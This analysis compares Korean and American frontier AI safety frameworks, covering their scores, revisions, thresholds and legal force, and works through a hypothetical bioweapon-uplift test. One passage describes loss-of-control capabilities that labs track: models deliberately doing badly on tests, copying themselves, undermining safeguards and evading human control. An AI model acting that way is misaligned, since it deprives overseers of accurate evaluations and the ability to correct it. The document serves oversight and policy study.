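Governance was Naver's strongest area, and it scored higher there than Google DeepMind. Naver's board-level risk committee and its schedule for reviewing models each scored 90% on their criteria, and together they account for about a third of its total score. The committee's criterion is half of the oversight section, which is a fifth of the governance part, which is a quarter of the total. The committee therefore added about 2.3 percentage points, and the schedule added 1.1 by the same calculation.

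The high mark for Naver's review schedule is generous, because Naver never specified what a review would test. OpenAI got 0% on the same criterion for not stating how often it tests its models, but it does define the dangerous abilities it looks for, which is more valuable than setting a fixed schedule. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. They also took every document at face value, so a company with careful staff but a short document could score badly.

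Anthropic's 34% is also low. No company reached 50% in any of the four parts, and a framework combining the best features of all twelve would have scored only 54%. The standard is deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods.

### Whether Samsung published a frontier framework

Samsung was not among the twelve companies. The American nonprofit METR, which introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, keeps an index of them called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In late 2025, the index included Naver's document among the published policies. It listed Samsung separately, with a note that the company "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework". It also listed IBM separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices. METR does not grade or endorse the documents it lists.

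*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is harsher, counting eight of the 20 organisations that had signed the Seoul Commitments as having failed to publish a framework as promised. METR's index contains six signatories with no document, plus IBM and Samsung, so Samsung is almost certainly one of the eight. That is a fair judgment of the content of Samsung's document.

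The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025. The highest grade was a B−, which went to Anthropic, and six companies got an F (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The group's announcement does not give the grades of Naver and Samsung, which were B− at best. It describes the thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

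None of these assessments covers Kakao or LG, which did not sign the Commitments. All of them also predate Naver's ASF 2.0.

### How Naver and the American companies revised their frameworks

The only outside assessment of ASF 2.0 appears to be a comparison with Naver's earlier text. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced how seven developers changed their frameworks from one version to the next. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, broke each document into individual commitments and classified every important change as a strengthening, a weakening or an addition. Removing a commitment or moving it to another document is in the same category as a weakening here:

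| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 framework to ASF 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Only two of the 17 commitments Zhu found in Naver's 2024 framework survived without an important change. Of the other 15, 11 (73%) became weaker or disappeared. The share for all the revisions in the study was 75%, so Naver's revision was fairly typical. Zhu's count of nine additions is probably too high, because Zhu worked from an English summary page of the 2024 framework.

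These figures should be treated with some caution because Claude models did much of the classification and no other person checked it independently. The counts also weight every change equally, although a promise to stop developing a dangerous model matters far more than a promise to update a document.

Zhu also examined whether readers could learn about the changes from the companies' announcements. Naver clearly announced seven of its 24 changes, mentioned 11 only in general terms and did not mention six. Across the companies that gave any account of their revisions, weakenings were less likely to be reported than strengthenings. Zhu does not conclude that the companies hid the weakenings on purpose, since the staff who write announcements may simply be proud of what they have added.

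As a rough estimate using SaferAI's weights, Naver's score would probably stay close to 10% under ASF 2.0. Naver would lose 1.1 points without the review schedule. It would probably also lose some of the 0.8 points it got for its rules on when to release a system, because ASF 2.0 contains no instruction to withhold one. The risk officer and the new AI Safety Center could add about one point.

The American companies' most important changes concern what happens when a model is too dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It explained this decision at length but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic had loosened its security standard against disloyal insiders one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that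 standard.

The second version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI also removed its safety drills and its emphasis on searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. It had earlier committed to giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but it made this optional and did not include the change in its list of changes.

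Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds harder to check. The threshold covered AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. DeepMind removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. But its latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, so not all the American frameworks have become steadily weaker.

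The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular comparison of AI companies by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, came to a similar conclusion in July. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

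### The documents side by side

The table compares the Korean documents with the American frameworks in force in late 2026: Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. The American frameworks can change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, but *The Conscience Fallacy*, a paper published in November 2026, still cites it.

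| | Naver | Samsung | Kakao | LG | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | No | No | Weapons, in its test questions | Loss of control, in its risk list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds defined | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluations specified | Safety of services | Benchmarks and red teaming | Safety of answers | Safety of answers | Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous capabilities |
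| Safeguards tied to thresholds | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, but adjustable | Yes, but adjustable |
| Condition for halting | None | None | A committee can refuse a launch | None | Unilateral promise to pause removed | Partly defined | Barely defined |
| Outside review | Advice from experts | None required | Some joint tests | None required | Some | Optional | Very little |
| Results published for each model | Not promised | Not promised | Some scores | Some scores | Yes | Yes | Partly |

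For Google DeepMind, the entries on halting, outside review and published results follow SaferAI's scores for version 3.0, which DeepMind revised in April 2026.

The Korean and US documents differ most on thresholds and evaluations. LG and Kakao publish more safety scores than Naver or Samsung, but those scores only measure the safety of a model's answers. The US companies promise to test how much dangerous help a model can give, and to add safeguards if it can give too much.

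US laboratories have also made loss of control easier to investigate. OpenAI divides it into several abilities, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test, copying itself and undermining safeguards. Google DeepMind has two levels for reasoning that could allow a model to evade human control. Naver's 2024 framework listed no such abilities. Even so, Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they studied were much vaguer about how to contain a model with these abilities than about how to prevent misuse.

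The Korean documents cover far more everyday harms than the US ones. LG lists 226 risks, while most of the frameworks in SaferAI's study cover two to four broad areas. The longer list does not make LG more thorough, because frontier safety frameworks are narrow by design. Microsoft, for instance, manages other AI risks through a separate programme. The Korean companies could likewise keep their current procedures for bias, privacy and false answers and add a short document about severe risks.

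The American frameworks also have some legal force. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to justify any important change within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. That is about 50 times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which does not penalise a company for breaking its own framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also send each update to the European AI Office within five business days.

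So far, these rules do not seem to have made revisions more transparent. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60% of important changes in revisions made before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in those made afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so the increase may not mean much.

### A model that can help with a biological weapon

The differences between the documents matter most when a test has a bad result. Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot. Testers ask 100 people with no training in biology to plan the production of a known biological weapon. Half have only a search engine, and the other half also have the chatbot. Two people in the search-only group produce a workable plan, compared with 20 in the chatbot group.

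None of the four Korean documents requires this test, so the company might never learn how dangerous its chatbot was. But South Korea's AI Safety Institute could run the test and report the result.

Naver would probably classify the chatbot as a general service with a broad scope and prepare safety measures before launch. But its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has no rule that would stop the launch if those measures failed.

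Samsung would choose a remedy and retest the model, but it could still sell a product that uses it if the second test had the same result.

LG would record the risk in its ethical impact assessment and set a deadline for the remedy, which could fall after the release.

Kakao has the best procedure of the four developers for this case, because its risk management committee could refuse the launch. But no published rule would require the committee to refuse, and the approval step may not apply if Kakao only releases the model for others to download.

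Under OpenAI's framework, a model that gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat reaches the "High" level, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

Anthropic also has a threshold for this kind of help and would have to protect the model against misuse. Google DeepMind would compare the result with its critical capability level for such weapons. If the model had reached that level, DeepMind would prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough to release. An "appropriate governance function" would then judge the safety case. An earlier version of DeepMind's framework named three councils, which made it clearer who was responsible.

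If the company adds a filter but one in five determined attackers still gets past it, the American frameworks offer much less certainty. Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind can consider how much danger its model would add beyond what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI would normally have to withhold the chatbot, but it could relax its requirements if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It would first have to publicly acknowledge the change and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

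A less dramatic test result would also be open to dispute. If two of 50 people succeeded with a search engine and five of 50 with the chatbot, the success rate would rise from 4% to 10%, but that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Amazon's framework, for example, sets a threshold of "material uplift" in making such weapons and uses comparative tests to measure it, but Stelling and colleagues point out that Amazon does not define how much help is material.

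The American frameworks therefore cannot guarantee that a company will not release a dangerous model. But employees, journalists and regulators could compare a result like the first one with a published threshold and ask the company what safeguards it had added. If Naver or Samsung released the same chatbot, critics could call the decision reckless but could not show that it broke a rule in the company's current framework.

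### Whether companies behind the frontier need thresholds

The Korean companies can defend their approach by arguing that their models are not frontier AI and so fall outside the Seoul Commitments. The government seems to agree that the models are not at the frontier. Han (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, reports that in August officials were considering reorganising the sovereign model programme around "frontier AI", which suggests they did not think the existing teams had reached that level.

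This defence makes practical sense. Testing whether a model can help with weapons is expensive and requires rare expertise. If an attacker can already download a stronger Chinese model, a weaker Korean one may add almost no danger, and the company might do more good by spending the money on preventing fraud or protecting children.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept a version of this reasoning by allowing themselves to consider what competitors have released. But a company has to know what its own model can do before it can conclude that the model adds little. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could fall across the industry if every company measures its risks against those of its competitors. LG could justify a release by pointing to a Chinese model, whose developer could then cite LG's model to justify its next one.

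A bigger weakness of the defence is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its rank. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 fourteen months later, and would have to test it to find out whether it can provide as much information about biological weapons as Claude Opus 4 could.

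Naver and LG have both used the word "frontier" to promote their models. A company may use the word loosely in marketing, but it is hard to accept a developer promoting a model as frontier and then treating it as behind the frontier when deciding what to test.

Naver's future models could be much more powerful. In July 2026 NAVER (2026) announced plans with the chip company Nvidia and the investor Brookfield to expand the first stage of an AI computing project in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, 200 megawatts would be enough for 100,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, they could reach the AI Basic Act's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Other Korean and American developers will also use the site, but Naver could reach the threshold in about four months with a tenth of the chips. A threshold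 that seems unnecessary for Naver's current models could therefore become important within one or two generations.

The defence is weakest for open-weight models, which LG, Naver and Kakao have all released. An attacker can remove their safeguards, so a weaker open model could be more useful than a stronger closed one that refuses to help.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a well-equipped attacker might do with it by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level. LG's safety benchmark could not measure how K-EXAONE would behave after similar retraining.

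Naver and Samsung have a further reason to set thresholds, because they promised in Seoul to do so. Several other signatories with fairly weak models wrote frameworks about severe risks, even though they too could have argued that the promise covers only frontier models. Cohere, for example, excludes some dangers, such as AI that copies itself, but explains that it finds the evidence for them too immature, a reason readers can dispute.

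The argument from danger also applies to Kakao and LG, although neither company made this promise. The argument is stronger for LG than for Samsung, whose models mostly run inside its own products.

A small company can also set a threshold without running every expensive test on every model. Magic, an American startup that develops AI for programming, uses benchmark scores as warning signs and has promised to evaluate its models every quarter. Its board must approve any change to these benchmarks. METR has written a sample framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which the Korean companies could adapt.

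Naver, for instance, could choose a public benchmark of biological knowledge and promise a full weapons test for any model that scores at least as high as Claude Opus 4, with a lower threshold for open-weight models.
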